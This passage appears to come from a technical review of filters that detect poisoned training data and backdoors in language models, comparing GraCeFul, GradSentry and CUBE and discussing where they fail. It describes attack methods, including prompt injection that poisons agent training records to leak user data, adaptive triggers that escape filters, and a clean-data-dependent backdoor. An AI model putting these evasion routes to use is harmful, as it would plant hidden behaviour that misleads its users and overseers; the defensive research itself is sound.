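A defender couldn't choose the best settings this way, because the researchers identified them by retraining the model and testing the actual trigger.

The number of directions clearly mattered when poison was rare. At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average with one to three directions, but only 10.8% with ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, under which the direction of rare poison may rank well below the first few. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

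The choice of representation also matters. For the fixed trigger at 10%, CodeBERT's representations gave the best result in the table, while CodeT5's left the attack success rate at 100%. This experiment compared models, not layers. According to Le and colleagues, the 2020 study that first adapted the filter to code got its best results from the outputs of the encoder (the part of the network that reads the code) and its attention layer.

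The two studies disagree about adaptive triggers, although both tested code summarization with CodeBERT and CodeT5. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that most adaptive triggers escape the filter and that the attack remains effective after filtering. In the later study, adaptive triggers were the easiest to stop. The first study's figures are counts of detected examples, while the later study's figures measure attack success after retraining. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because a filter that misses 98.6% of the poisoned examples should leave a working backdoor.

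Le and colleagues also recommend judging a filter by the share of the remaining data that is clean rather than by its detection rate, because the clean share correlated more strongly with attack success (0.76 against 0.31). This advice is hard to assess because the two measures should rank filters almost identically at a fixed poisoning rate, yet at a 5% rate their correlations with attack success were 0.57 and −0.05.

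The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attack success rate for grammatical triggers fell from 100% to 50% when they raised the number of directions from 10 to 50. The clean share of the remaining data was the same in both cases, so the improvement may be due to chance. The success rate of the adaptive attack fell from 25% to 12.5%, and that of the fixed attack stayed at 100%.

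### Clustering gradients when there are no labels

Instruction tuning has the same problem as function summaries. Developers train a language model on requests paired with good answers, and almost every answer is different. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) handle this with a filter called GraCeFul, which clusters all the examples in the dataset by their gradients.

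GraCeFul uses the matrix $W$ that converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one example, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to this matrix is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=\sum_t (p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ contains the predicted probabilities at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. Each term combines the model's error with its representation of the text so far. If many poisoned answers contain the same unexpected words, their gradients share similar terms. The gradient therefore does part of the job of a class label, because it reflects the answer as well as the request.

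For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has about 131 million entries. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result. This leaves about 2 million numbers per example, which principal component analysis reduces to 32. GraCeFul then divides the examples into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It needs no fine-tuning on the suspect data, so the poison can't change the network that supplies the gradients.

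The choice of layer matters here too. The filter still stopped every attack when it used gradients from the last attention layer instead of the output matrix. When it used gradients from the first attention layer, the attacks succeeded 60% to 99% of the time after filtering.

### Scoring each gradient separately

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by measuring how many directions each gradient uses. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are its singular values. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_j$. The outlier score is the entropy of these shares:

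$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score is 0 when one pattern accounts for everything and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. With only two patterns and a denominator of $\log 2$, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.47. The researchers argue that a poisoned example scores higher because it must teach both the normal task and the backdoor. The filter uses a gap between low and high scores to set its threshold. If there is no clear gap, it removes examples that score above 0.7.

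The researchers compared CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry on Llama 2, using four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples. The attacker added rare words to 10% of the questions and ended each answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The table shows detection rates, with false removal rates calculated from the reported F1 scores in brackets. The last three columns show how much of an unpoisoned dataset each filter removed:

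| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry | CUBE, no poison | GraCeFul, no poison | GradSentry, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% (20.3%) | 88.5% (0.0%) | 100% (8.9%) | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% (33.8%) | 100% (0.0%) | 100% (0.0%) | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 100% (44.2%) | 100% (0.0%) | 100% (0.1%) | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% (9.2%) | 99.4% (0.0%) | 100% (0.6%) | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

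All three filters reduced the attack success rate to zero in these tests. GraCeFul was the most precise on poisoned datasets, but it discarded nearly half of the unpoisoned WebQA data. It always divides a dataset into two clusters and, unlike activation clustering, has no test for whether the smaller one is poisoned.

The share of clean examples that CUBE removes varies widely, even between similar tests. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, Zhao and colleagues' figures for NQ imply that it removed 9% of the clean examples, while Wu and colleagues' imply 66%. Both teams used Llama 2 and poisoned 10% of the data, although their trigger sentences differed slightly.

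GradSentry also detected all the poisoned examples at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. At rates above 50%, the F1 scores of the two clustering filters fell to 50% or less, as expected of filters that keep the larger group.

These high detection rates may depend on the type of attack. The gradient contains one simple pattern per token, so if the loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer has an entropy of zero. Most answers in these datasets are short, and the attacker's ending makes them much longer. GradSentry may therefore be partly measuring answer length, in which case long, genuine answers could look suspicious, and an attack that replaces one short answer with another might be harder to find.

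Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. This attacker adds ordinary sentences to the question and keeps half or 70% of the genuine answer before the malicious ending. GradSentry still found every poisoned example in all eight tests. However, the attacker always used the same ending, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the malicious answers vary.

Changing the layer that supplies the gradients could make GradSentry useless. With several middle layers, its F1 score was 18.18%, exactly the score for flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. For one of these layers, the best possible threshold would have given an F1 score of 95.4%, so the gradients did separate most poisoned examples from clean ones, but the automatic threshold failed.

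Poisoned examples also had higher scores in six other models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and GLM-4 with 9 billion, but the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore remove too many or too few examples when used with another.

### The cost of filtering more data

Filtering takes much less time than training in these experiments, but the time can grow quickly. Wu and colleagues report that, on one dataset, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114 minutes, while fine-tuning without a defense took 252 minutes. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a million examples would take between 6 and 14 hours on one graphics processor.

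Clustering can scale less well because it may compare every pair of examples. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, and storing one four-byte distance for each would take 2 terabytes. A defender could cluster smaller batches, but a batch might contain too few poisoned examples to form a group.

Training data for AI agents is harder to filter because each example can be a long record of actions. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. In one version, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and a stronger agent follows them while generating training examples for a smaller one, so the attacker never touches the training data. On one benchmark, this attack put 200 poisoned records into a set of 4,000.

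A poisoned record may contain only one malicious action among many ordinary ones. Averaging representations or gradients over the whole record would weaken the signal, so a filter might need to score each action separately. Boisvert and colleagues found that existing defenses, including data screening, either failed to stop the attacks or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

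Most of these tests define an attack by its poisoning rate. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes, even though the larger models trained on much more clean data. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the data.

In a set of 10 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.0025%. A filter that removes a fixed 10% would discard a million documents to find them. Even at its lowest false removal rate, 0.06% on two of the unpoisoned datasets, GradSentry would remove about 6,000 clean documents, or 24 for each poisoned one. At its WebQA rate, it would remove more than a million.

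Detection also becomes harder in theory as the poisoned share shrinks. In the lemma behind spectral signatures, the required distance between the clean and poisoned means rises from 7.7 standard deviations at 10% poison to about 490 at 0.0025%. The corresponding threshold for robust whitening only about doubles, but its guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, doubling the dataset makes the required number of examples eight times as large, so collecting more data never satisfies the requirement.

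A filter could remove a fixed number of documents, such as 1,000, instead of a percentage of the data, and lose almost no clean data. But the poison would then have to rank in the top 0.01% of 10 million documents for the filter to catch it, and the attacker could respond by adding more poisoned documents.

Dividing the data into smaller groups may be more useful. If all 250 poisoned documents come from one website that contributed 25,000 documents, they make up 1% of that group. However, this works only if the grouping keeps the poisoned documents together, and an attacker could spread them over many sources.

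### Clean examples that make poison work

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an attack for which clean data was necessary, although filter designers usually assume that clean data dilutes poison. The researchers told a language model to answer in German and had it generate number sequences for a user called Michael. They had the same model generate sequences for users with other names without that instruction. They then fine-tuned a second model, called the student, on both sets of sequences.

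A student trained only on the few thousand poisoned sequences still answered in English. When the researchers added the clean sequences, the student answered in German whenever the prompt included the name Michael, and in English for other names. The student probably learned from the contrast between the two sets to connect the name with the small differences between the sequences.

This is a problem for any filter that judges a group of examples by training a model on that group alone. The poisoned sequences would appear harmless, and the clean ones are harmless. Inspecting the text also helps little, because both sets are lists of numbers with no German in them. More generally, generated data can pass a content screen and still misalign a model that trains on it.

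A filter could separate the examples by name, but an ordinary dataset with many users might form the same groups. Adding verified clean examples to dilute suspected poison is also risky here, because the clean examples could supply the contrast that the backdoor depends on.
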